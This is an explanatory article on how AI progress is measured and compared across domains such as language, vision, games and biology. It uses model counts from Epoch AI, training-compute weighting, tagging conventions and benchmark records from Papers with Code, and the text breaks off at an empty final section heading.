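# How frontier AI progress is distributed across language, science and games

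## What it means to say that AI progress is concentrated in one domain

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances at different rates in different application areas. Researchers call these areas *domains*, and the usual examples are language, vision, games, biology and mathematics. They compare domains by the number of models built for each, the records those models hold, the computing power that went into them, or what the models can do. A claim that AI progress is concentrated in one domain always depends on a comparison like these, and it can be true by one measure and false by another.

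A domain's share of the largest AI models may be a poor guide to its share of AI progress. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, lists the known models that took more than 10^23 (a one followed by 23 zeros) arithmetic operations to train. The first two, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, date from 2017 and played the board game Go. The next, Google's language model Meena, appeared in 2020. Most later entries are language models, and none play games. By October 2024, 198 of the 221 known models above the threshold were language models, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). At the end of 2017, every known model above the threshold played Go, but it would have been rash to infer that most AI progress that year was in Go. It would be just as rash to infer from the 2024 count alone that most AI progress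 is in language.

### The basic terms

A domain is a label that someone assigns to a model. Epoch AI uses broad labels, so "language" covers many different tasks, and one model can have several labels. Galactica, a language model that also handles biology tasks, counts under both language and biology, so the domains' shares can add up to more than 100%. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which draws on the same database, sorts models by the area they are primarily for. The label therefore describes a model's purpose, and the model may be good at tasks well outside it.

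Language's share also depends on how models are classified. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues put models that handle both text and images in a separate category, and language accounted for 69 of 81 models, or 85%. The October figure includes such models under language. Classifying the April list the same way raises language's share to 91%.

Researchers compare systems within a domain using a *benchmark*. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a standard definition of a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, or scoring rule, that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. ImageNet, probably the best-known benchmark in computer vision, consists of over 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes (*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, 2022). A system has to assign each image to its class, and a lower error rate counts as progress.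 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a slightly wider definition that also includes tests involving interaction with people.

A *state-of-the-art result* beats every earlier result on a recognised test. Which tests count as recognised is a matter of convention. Epoch AI accepts a benchmark if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. It also makes exceptions, as it did for the weather model GraphCast, which qualified through a comparison with other forecasting models on a weather database that nobody had set up as a benchmark.

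Each such result moves the *frontier*, the best performance that any AI system has reached in a domain at a given date. The frontier in Go at the end of 2017 was AlphaGo Zero's performance. Confusingly, Epoch AI uses "frontier models" to mean the models with the most training compute at their release, the top five on one page of its documentation and the top ten in its *Data on AI Models* (2025). A small protein model could therefore hold the frontier in biology while using far too little training compute to be one of Epoch AI's frontier models.

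A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, is an example. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation: the top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems reachable. If only the first holds, they call it stagnation, because every model may be stuck at a low score.

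Akhtar and colleagues also built an index that divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the expected error in that gap. It converts the ratio R into exp(−R²), so a value near 1 means the gap is mostly noise. Suppose the best model gets 95% right on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%. To keep very large test sets from dominating the results, they treat the test as if it had only about 32 questions, the square root of 1,000. The expected error is then about 6 percentage points, R is 0.33 and the index is 0.89, which they class as high. With all 1,000 questions counted, the error would be about 1 point and the index 0.03.

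Under the study's setting, 29 of 60 language benchmarks scored high or very high on the saturation index. Removing the discount hardly changes the benchmarks' ranking, but only 18% of them stay in the same band, so the ranking is more robust than the number rated high or very high. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. Saturation matters for comparisons between domains because a saturated benchmark yields few meaningful new records, even if systems keep improving at the work it was supposed to represent.

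*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. The first, which works for many language models, multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The second multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI applies both to Meta's Llama 2-70B. The first gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The second, based on records of about 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

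Epoch AI calls a model *large-scale* if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 5,000 times that threshold.

### Learning from data and learning from reward

Developers train models in two main ways, and they have used each of them in games as well as in language.

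In *pre-training*, a model learns by predicting data. GPT-3 repeatedly guessed the next word in long stretches of text, mostly from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, according to *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021). After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the correct word slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text itself contains the correct word.

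In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to score better. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a program that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the technical account by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives the reward as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In every position, a search guided by the program's neural network looks ahead and usually finds a stronger move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's preferred moves more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The first full run took about three days and 4.9 million games.

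To compare the two methods, the same researchers trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human experts' moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Training a system to predict makes it resemble its data, including any mistakes by the human players. Training by reward doesn't have this limit, but it requires a reliable way to tell a win from a loss.

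Developers have used both prediction and reward to train game-playing systems and language models. The earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves and then learned from reward. AlphaGo Master still used human data, and only AlphaGo Zero used none. Language models also learned from prediction first, and developers then added reward, initially in the form of human judgements of the models' answers. More recently, developers have turned to rewards that a program can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach in large part to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

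An early version of that model, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained network. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came from comparing its answers with known ones, running its code, and checking that it kept to a required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the success to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Go also has a reliable checker, since the rules determine who has won. A database still lists DeepSeek-R1 under language, and a count by domain doesn't show that reinforcement learning had already worked in games.

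### Specialised systems and general-purpose models

A *specialised system*, such as AlphaGo Zero, is built and trained for a single domain. A *general-purpose model* serves many domains, and GPT-3 is an early example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that this single network translated text, answered questions, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic. The researchers gave it each task in words, with a few examples, and did no further training.

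European law now has to distinguish general-purpose AI models from narrower ones. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission proposes a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to play chess or video games, or to model the weather, does not qualify, even though it used ten times the threshold amount of compute. The Commission argues that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings so wide a range of abilities.

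The rule has exceptions in both directions. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would meet the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission would not regard it as general-purpose. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

General-purpose models make it somewhat harder to assign progress to a single domain. When a specialised system improves, the domain is clear. But when a language model gets better at mathematics, the improvement can correctly be classified under language in a count of models or under mathematics in a count of mathematical records.

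### Four things a share can be a share of

The claim that language accounts for most AI progress may mean that most new models are language models, that most new records are set on language benchmarks, that most training compute goes into language, or that systems have gained the most ability in language. The following figures are invented and describe a year with only three domains. In this example, practitioners in each domain listed 100 representative tasks in January, and the last row shows how many more of them the best system could do in December.

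| Invented year | Games | Language | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Records set | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | 10 | 970 | 20 |
| Tasks gained, out of 100 | 2 | 7 | 12 |

Biology has 56% of the models, games hold half of the records, and language uses 97% of the compute. Biology also leads on ability, but that lead may be unrelated to how many models it has. One of its 45 models could be responsible for all twelve tasks, and the other 44 could be minor variants. Games could hold so many records because researchers score each of twenty video games as a separate benchmark, and language may have set few because its main benchmarks are saturated.

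The last row, gains in ability, is what most people mean by "progress", but it is the only one of the four quantities that does not strictly have shares. Models, records and operations can each be added up across domains, at least roughly, so it makes sense to speak of a domain's share of them. A task in biology and a task in chess have no common unit. Counting biology's 12 of the 21 tasks gained as 57% of the year's progress would assume that all the tasks on the three lists were worth the same, and nothing in the lists supports that.

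Many published figures use Epoch AI's list of *notable models*. A model can qualify for the list through a state-of-the-art result, more than 5,000 citations, a high training cost, over a million monthly users or historical importance, so a share of notable models mixes records, spending and popularity. Epoch AI describes its coverage as most thorough for language and vision and probably worse for more specialised domains such as audio generation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on the list, cautions that it is selected manually and is not a census. Part of language's lead in the count of models may therefore come from the compilers searching that domain more thoroughly.

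### Why forecasters ask

Forecasters study how progress is distributed because they hope to predict where a *general system* will come from, meaning one that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks, including tasks it was not built for. People have long drawn this inference, and from more than one leading domain. In October 2017 a news report in *Nature*, *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, presented AlphaGo Zero's ability to train itself as a crucial step towards an AI that could tackle any task. Four years later the *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* drew a similar lesson from GPT-3, whose ability to generalise from a few examples seemed to imply that general intelligence might be held back only by scale and training data. Rahman and colleagues expected developers to keep prioritising language in the next generation of the largest models, even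 as those models took in images and other data.

Concluding that general systems will come from a domain because most of the progress is there requires two more assumptions. Whatever is counted as progress has to turn into ability, and that ability has to carry over to other domains, which researchers call *transfer*. AlphaGo Zero met the first condition about as well as any system could. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply its technique to protein folding and the search for new materials, but the trained program could only play Go. GPT-3, by contrast, used the same trained network for translation and arithmetic.

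## Counting AI models by domain and weighing them by training compute

The easiest way to compare domains is to count the models built for each. The usual source is Epoch AI's database, which held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, reliable documents must show that a model existed and was relevant to machine learning. The model must also contain a part that learns, and somebody must actually have trained it. The database therefore excludes chess programs that run entirely on hand-written rules.

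Fewer than a third of the entries are notable models. In a slightly later version of the database, 1,128 of 3,731 entries were notable, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. A model needs to meet only one criterion to count as notable, but some of the criteria change over time. The cost criterion requires more than $1 million in 2023 prices or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student report that profiles the database, puts the highest recorded cost at about $388 million, so the threshold in early 2026 was about $3.9 million. Epoch AI's staff can also mark a model as notable at their discretion, for example because it does an important task at unusually low cost.

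Epoch AI also uses judgement to decide whether a model was "state of the art". It asks whether there is good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at the time for "a task of genuine interest". The evidence is usually a result on a recognised benchmark, but a good study of users' preferences or a convincing demonstration also counts. For example, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* counts as notable because its program advanced the state of the art in game playing and the paper has more than 5,000 citations. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* doesn't count as notable because it used small models to study how performance grows with compute and did not try to set a record.

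A model meets this criterion whether it leads on one narrow benchmark or on twenty, so a count of models can look quite different from a count of records.

### The counts

The database has 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. Since 2018 it has 1,801 language models and 536 vision models, a ratio of more than three to one. Epoch AI describes its coverage of the earlier period as fair but less thorough, so a more careful search might reverse vision's lead of only 21 models, but language's lead since 2018 is far too large to be reversed that way.

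These figures leave out every other domain. Malik's more detailed profile of an early 2026 snapshot covers 3,237 models, of which 3,153 had at least one domain tag. The table shows how many models were tagged with only one domain, for selected domains.

| Only tag | Models | Share of tagged models |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 1,415 | 44.9% |
| Biology | 375 | 11.9% |
| Vision | 270 | 8.6% |
| Image generation | 161 | 5.1% |
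| Speech | 121 | 3.8% |
| Games | 50 | 1.6% |
| Robotics | 39 | 1.2% |
| Materials science | 16 | 0.5% |
| Earth science | 15 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.3% |

Mathematics has a very small share here, partly because general-purpose models now do much of the mathematical work and are listed under language. Another ten models are tagged as both language and mathematics.

Part of language's lead comes from variants of existing models. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers to list only the version that used the most compute, but models that other developers built on top of it can have their own entries. Malik's *70 Years of AI* traces 55 models in the database back to Meta's Llama 2, more than the number of models with only the games tag.

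Restricting the count to notable models changes the picture for biology. In June 2025 only 45 of 368 biology models met a notability criterion, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. The early 2026 snapshot had 981 notable models in all, so biology's share of them was probably around 5%, less than half its share of all models. (The two counts are some months apart, so this is only a rough estimate.)

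Language also leads among notable models. Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* shows that language has outpaced image recognition, games and biology, with rapid growth starting around 2017. Small domains are harder to follow in such charts. For example, Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by domain* groups any domain with fewer than ten systems under "Other".

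### Models with more than one tag

Anyone who turns these counts into shares has to decide what to do with a model that has two or three tags. Take ten invented models. Five have only the language tag, one has only vision and one has only games. Two have "vision, language" and one has "biology, language", in that order. There are three obvious ways to count them:

| Counting rule | Language | Vision | Games | Biology | Total |
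|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tag counts | 80% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 130% |
| First tag only | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Each model split equally among its tags | 65% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 100% |

Language has between 50% and 80% of the same ten models, depending on the counting rule. The first-tag rule also depends on the order in which someone entered the tags. If the tags were reversed on the three models that have two, language would have 80% under that rule, vision 10% and biology 0%. Splitting each model equally between its tags avoids this problem, but it assumes that a model that reads both text and images is exactly half a vision model.

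The order of tags varies in the database. Malik's table has 150 models tagged multimodal, language and vision, in four different orders. "Multimodal" comes first for 93 of them and "language" for 57, so counting each model only under its first tag would put none of them under vision, although they all handle images.

Across the whole snapshot, the choice of counting rule changes vision's share more than language's. Language has 45% of the tagged models if only single-tag models count, 47% by first tag, and at least 51% if every tag counts. Vision has 9%, 11% and at least 16% under the same rules. The every-tag figures are minimums because Malik doesn't break down the rarest combinations, which cover 289 models. Splitting models among their tags gives language at least 47% and vision at least 11%. Language comes first under every rule. Biology is second by first tag, just ahead of vision,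 but vision probably overtakes it when every tag counts.

Our World in Data counts a model under every domain it is tagged with, and Epoch AI's June 2026 figures appear to do the same, since they include far more vision models than have vision as their only tag. Malik's percentages use only each model's first tag, so a difference between them and either of the other sources' percentages doesn't by itself show a trend.

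### How the search shapes the count

The database also reflects what its compilers were looking for. Epoch AI added many models that aren't notable because it came across them during other research, such as its work on algorithmic progress and on AI for biology. This probably increased the number of language models in the database. Malik found that 350 models have entries in a field for data on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text used to test language models.

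The effect is clearest in biology. In 2025 Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that a grant from Sentinel Bio had paid for a larger collection of more than 360 biology models. They prioritized recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a second project, also for Sentinel Bio. Researchers searched academic databases and preprint servers and found roughly 34,000 candidate papers. Language models screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and extracted the details of each AI model. This produced 1,196 models released since September 2024, over three times as many as the earlier collection had for all years combined.

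Epoch AI publishes these models as a separate database. If it had added them all to the early 2026 snapshot, biology's share of single-tag models would have tripled from 12% to about 36%, and language's would have fallen from 45% to 33%. These figures overstate the effect, because the snapshot already contained some of the 1,196 models, and a few are general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2. Even so, one well-funded search could have made biology's share roughly equal to language's without any new models being built. The shares for games and robotics in the table may be small partly because nobody has searched for those models as thoroughly.

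The two databases also define "notable" differently. In the biology search, a model counted as notable if its paper had over 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, and 72 models qualified. In the main database, a model that meets no other criterion needs more than 5,000 citations. That threshold used to be 1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and Epoch AI's *AI Models* still lists the old number. The increase probably hurts small fields most, because they have fewer researchers to cite each paper, but Epoch AI hasn't published a comparison of the domain shares before and after.

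Model counts for past years can also change. According to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, citation counts refresh every month, and staff regularly add older models they have newly identified as notable. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly totals may therefore not match those in its previous report.

Counts for recent years need particular care. In Malik's snapshot, the number of models rose from 520 for 2023 to 946 for 2024, then fell to 538 for 2025. By contrast, Stanford HAI's count of notable models, from a snapshot of 12 February 2026, fell from 119 to 98 and then 95 over the same years. The biology collection deliberately covered significant models from 2023 and 2024, which would have raised the totals for those years. The fall in 2025 is probably due in part to late entries, because less prominent models can take months to reach the database.

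### Weighing the models by compute

Counting models gives the same weight to a biology model trained with 10^17 FLOP, the low end of what Epoch AI found in its biology search, and to Grok 4, which used about five billion times as much training compute. Weighting by compute instead means adding up the training compute of all the models in a domain and dividing by the total for all domains.

Weighing models by training compute makes the result depend on very few of them. Of the 3,237 models in the early 2026 snapshot, 1,379 had a compute estimate. Their median was 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, but their mean was almost 500 times higher, at 1.64 × 10^24, which implies a total of about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 alone, at 5 × 10^26, makes up 22% of that total. A domain's share of compute therefore depends mostly on whether a handful of companies trained their largest models in it.

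Counting models and weighing them by compute can give very different pictures of a field, as biology shows. The largest training runs for biology-specific models used about 10^24 FLOP. In June 2025 Epoch AI had compute estimates for 147 biology models. If each had used 10^24 FLOP, which is far more than most did, together they would have used less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does, and it doesn't conclude that the field is falling behind. A small share of compute would be expected in such a field.

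Counting only the models above some threshold of compute is less lopsided. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 69 were language models, five combined vision and language, and seven used no text and learned from audio, images or games. Two of those seven were the Go models of 2017, which used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. A chart that starts later can hide this early lead. For example, Our World in Data's series of large-scale systems starts in 2019.

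The search for these models leaned towards language, but that is unlikely to explain language's majority on the list. Rahman and colleagues looked through chatbot leaderboards, and their Chinese-language searches used terms such as "chatbot" and "large AI model". For language's share to fall to half, they would have had to miss 57 large models in other domains. They also listed 86 models that might have passed the threshold but whose developers had not published enough to confirm it. The mix of domains among those models was broadly similar, with somewhat more image generation, video generation and robotics.

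However, the language label also covered some models trained to write code and some trained to predict protein sequences. The protein models could reasonably have counted as biology.

The April 2024 report is less reliable on growth because it gives two figures for the number of models that exceeded the threshold in 2020, 11 in one place and two in another. It counts 42 for 2023, so the annual number of large models grew either about fourfold or 21-fold in three years.

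By early 2026 the file of large-scale models had 491 entries, and Epoch AI later counted 521 models that had passed or might have passed 10^23 FLOP. The best comparison is probably with the 167 confirmed and unconfirmed models in April 2024, which makes the increase about threefold. Only the two Go models had passed this threshold in 2017, but hundreds of models now have, so it no longer identifies the largest ones.

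The gap between domains is wider at a threshold a hundred times higher. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, identifies 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Thirty were language models or multimodal models built around language. The other three, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, generated video. Epoch AI also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models that met this threshold and found none.

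Malik's analysis of the early 2026 data points to the same conclusion. It sorted models into four groups by parameters, compute, training data and hardware. Language was the largest domain in every group and was most dominant in the top group, while nearly all the biology models fell into the two lower groups. Multimodal models were more common in the upper two.

### What the compute figures hide

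Developers have become much less willing to publish the numbers behind these estimates. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose parameter counts, training data size or training time for several of the most compute-intensive models. In early 2026 the database lacked a compute estimate for 57% of its models. It then grew by 494 models, but the number with compute estimates rose by only 50. Epoch AI sometimes adds estimates later, so the gap may narrow, but a compute total for 2026 currently covers a small, unrepresentative share of the year's models.

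When developers publish too little about a model's training compute, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It then takes the median across the available benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

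An error of that size hardly matters when the domains differ by a factor of a hundred. These estimates also depend on performance, which is a more serious problem. If analysts infer a model's compute from its scores, they can't then use that compute as separate evidence that its domain is advancing.

The method also works better for language than for other domains. Language models share many benchmarks, but the leading image and video models have no standard ones, so Epoch AI compared them by users' preferences and by their developers' computing resources. It concluded that Sora and the two Veo models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, but gave no figure for any of them. Of the 33 models, 25 have a numerical estimate, and all 25 are language or multimodal models, so a sum of the estimates leaves out the video models entirely.

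A domain's share of "frontier models" also depends on whether the term covers the top five or the top ten models by training compute at release. Epoch AI defines the term both ways. Three of the 368 biology models met the top-ten definition, and fewer might meet the top-five one.

The largest omission may be the reinforcement learning that developers now also use to train language models on code, mathematics problems and sometimes games. Epoch AI's compute figure covers all of a model's training, and its domain tag applies to the whole model. The database has a separate field for compute used after pre-training, but in early 2026 only one of the 3,237 models had an entry.

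Suppose a developer trains a language model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and spends a quarter of that on mathematics problems. The mathematical training would use 10^26 FLOP, about a hundred times the training compute of the largest biology models, and all of it would count under language.

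## Counting record results on benchmarks by task area

Counting record results avoids part of this problem, because each result counts toward its benchmark's task area, regardless of how a database tags the model.

This method takes every dated score on each benchmark, marks each one that beats all earlier scores, and adds up the marks in each area. For example, Papers With Code 2, a community site that republishes an archive of older results, lists in *Video Games on atari game* how many human world records each of three systems has broken on Atari video games. MuZero broke 19 in 2019, Agent57 broke 18 in 2020 and GDI-H3 broke 22 in 2022. GDI-H3 gets a mark, but Agent57 doesn't because it scored below MuZero. MuZero gets one only if the first score on a benchmark counts as a record. Under that rule, anyone can add a record to an area by publishing a new benchmark with a score.

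Identifying a record result requires knowing whether higher or lower scores are better, which varies between benchmarks because some measure error. In a large study of benchmark results, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found 87 metrics for which some contributors seemed to have treated higher scores as better and others lower scores, and sorted them out by hand. Metric names are also inconsistent. Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) cleaned up the same data in *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* and found more than 800 metric names, with over 60 variants of a single metric in some cases.

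Missing scores can make the count of records too high as well as too low. Suppose four systems score 80, 85, 83 and 84, in that order. Leaving aside the first score, only the 85 is a record. If the 85 is missing from the data, the 83 and the 84 both count as records, and the benchmark has two instead of one.

### Papers with Code

The data for both studies came from Papers with Code, a website that Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched in July 2018. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), a history by a company that is building a replacement. Each leaderboard combined a task, a dataset and a metric, such as image classification on ImageNet, measured by accuracy. Software extracted some results from preprints, and volunteers entered others by hand.

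Meta closed Papers With Code without notice in July 2025, but its data survives. The table shows the number of benchmarks and papers in nine of the site's 16 areas, as listed by Papers With Code 2.

| Area | Benchmarks | Share of benchmarks | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 13,818 | 34.4% | 103,299 |
| Methodology | 8,038 | 20.0% | 197,695 |
| Natural language processing | 4,864 | 12.1% | 85,328 |
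| Medical | 3,618 | 9.0% | 52,177 |
| Audio | 2,576 | 6.4% | 13,863 |
| Robots | 800 | 2.0% | 21,044 |
| Playing games | 308 | 0.8% | 2,005 |
| Computer code | 190 | 0.5% | 1,618 |
| Reasoning | 140 | 0.3% | 1,912 |

These figures count benchmarks rather than records. Counting records would require going through the evaluation tables in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*. The number of benchmarks still matters, because a record can only be set where a benchmark exists. Vision has 45 times as many benchmarks as games and almost three times as many as language. In Epoch AI's database, however, language has more than three times as many models as vision since 2018.

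Some of vision's lead comes from the site listing the same benchmarks more than once. In Papers With Code 2's *Browse State-of-the-Art*, "Face Reconstruction" and "3D Face Reconstruction" have 413 benchmarks each, almost certainly the same 413. Game playing has fewer than 413 benchmarks in total. "Inverse tone mapping", a way of recovering brightness in photographs, appears twice with different punctuation, with nine benchmarks each time. According to Codesota, the site peaked at 9,327 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the 40,176 in the archive. Repetition may explain part of the gap, and the archive may also count each metric as a separate benchmark.

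The site has no separate area for the natural sciences. It lists weather forecasting, astronomy and automated theorem proving under ["Miscellaneous"](), along with marketing and fraud detection.

According to Papers With Code 2, weather forecasting has 14 benchmarks and 420 papers, while a task called "1 Image, 2*2 Stitching" has 114 benchmarks and eight papers. A raw count of record results could therefore give an obscure image task many more records than all of weather forecasting.

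### Correcting for the number of benchmarks

The number of benchmarks can decide which area leads, as a hypothetical year shows. Vision has ten benchmarks and language has two, all scored by the percentage of correct answers. On every vision benchmark the best score rises from 90 to 91, in one step on eight and in two steps on the other two. The best score on each language benchmark rises in two steps, from 60 to 66 to 72 on one and from 50 to 60 to 65 on the other.

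| Measure | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 12 | 4 |
| Records per benchmark | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 1 | 13.5 |
| Average share of errors removed | 10% | 30% |

Vision has three times as many records as language, but only because it has five times as many benchmarks. Dividing each area's records by its number of benchmarks corrects for this, and language then leads. Weighting every benchmark equally would not correct for it, since vision's ten benchmarks would still outweigh language's two.

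Records per benchmark still counts a gain of half a point the same as a gain of ten points. The last two rows account for the size of each gain. Going from 90% to 91% removes one of the ten remaining percentage points of error, or 10%, while going from 60% to 72% removes 12 of 40, or 30%.

This calculation assumes that a perfect score is possible. Ott and colleagues point out that it may not be, for example if some of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. If the highest achievable score on the vision benchmarks were 92, vision models would have eliminated half of their avoidable errors, and vision would lead again.

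Ott and colleagues avoid having to guess the ceiling by comparing each gain with the benchmark's own history:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first score)

Suppose the first scores were 71 on each vision benchmark and 48 and 35 on the two language ones. The year's gains then make up 5% of all the progress so far on the vision benchmarks and 50% on the language ones. The values of r add up to 1 over a benchmark's whole life, so twenty tiny records count for no more than one large one. The measure is good for finding when progress happened, but it can overstate progress on new benchmarks, because if a benchmark's first score dates from this year, all of its progress falls in this year, however small it is.

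Even a fair average depends on which tests go into it. *State-of-the-Art*, a paper on benchmarking culture, makes this point about GLUE, whose overall score is a simple average of nine language tasks, and calls that choice somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of an average over all the benchmarks in an area.

### The record up to 2022

Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks from Papers with Code, 2,447 in vision and 1,318 in language. (Their earlier abstract gives the number as 1,688.) Only 51% of the 3,765 had results from three or more dates. The rest could have had at most one record after the first score, and many could have had none.

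The most popular 10% of language datasets and 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020, although Ott and colleagues note that language was an exception.

To see how progress on a benchmark typically unfolds, Ott and colleagues took the 654 benchmarks with enough data, meaning at least five entries over at least a year. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so this gave 1,079 curves. An algorithm sorted them into three groups by shape:

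| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little further gain | 378 | 35% |
| Little gain, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The 35% figure is the study's closest estimate of the share of benchmarks that saturated quickly, but it probably includes some that stagnated without being saturated, because researchers got stuck or lost interest. The sample also covers only 17% of the benchmarks and leaves out those that hardly anybody used.

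Large gains in language clustered around 2018 and 2019, while gains in vision followed no such simple pattern. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks was hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts. Growth in the number of benchmarks with new records then stalled in 2020, more markedly in language than in vision. GPT-3 was released that year, so a count of records would have suggested that progress in language was slowing just as the field produced its first well-known general-purpose model.

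Papers with Code also missed most records. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets, and estimated that the site had captured about a third of the papers with record results. Only 14 papers in the sample reported a record, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If the site's volunteers were more thorough in some areas than in others, the areas' shares of records would also be wrong.

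The same data can show who sets the records. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) analysed around 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. It grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using more than co-authorship. Communities that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to improve the record. Most were American or Asian universities working with technology giants such as Google or Facebook, according to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study.

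Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending these findings beyond the benchmarks they chose. They also argue that results below the record reflect useful work, such as technical innovations and savings in resources. A count of records also leaves out a system that matches the best score at a tenth of the cost.

### What has changed since

No single source has replaced Papers with Code. Its old address now leads to a Hugging Face page of popular papers, without the leaderboards. In February 2026, Hugging Face began letting benchmark datasets host their own leaderboards (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). In May, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) described a revival of the site by a member of Hugging Face's open-source team. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results. Counting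 records from before and after July 2025 still means combining sources with different coverage, so a rise or fall where they meet may reflect the change in coverage rather than a change in AI progress.

Benchmarks also now saturate quickly. Among the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 43% of those released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. They note that this trend is not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation index is calculated on the assumption that larger tests are less noisy.

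The developers of the largest models also report results on a fairly small set of tests. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Papers with Code had thousands for language alone. A new record in a neglected area may now go unnoticed because no large developer runs the test.

### One model, many records

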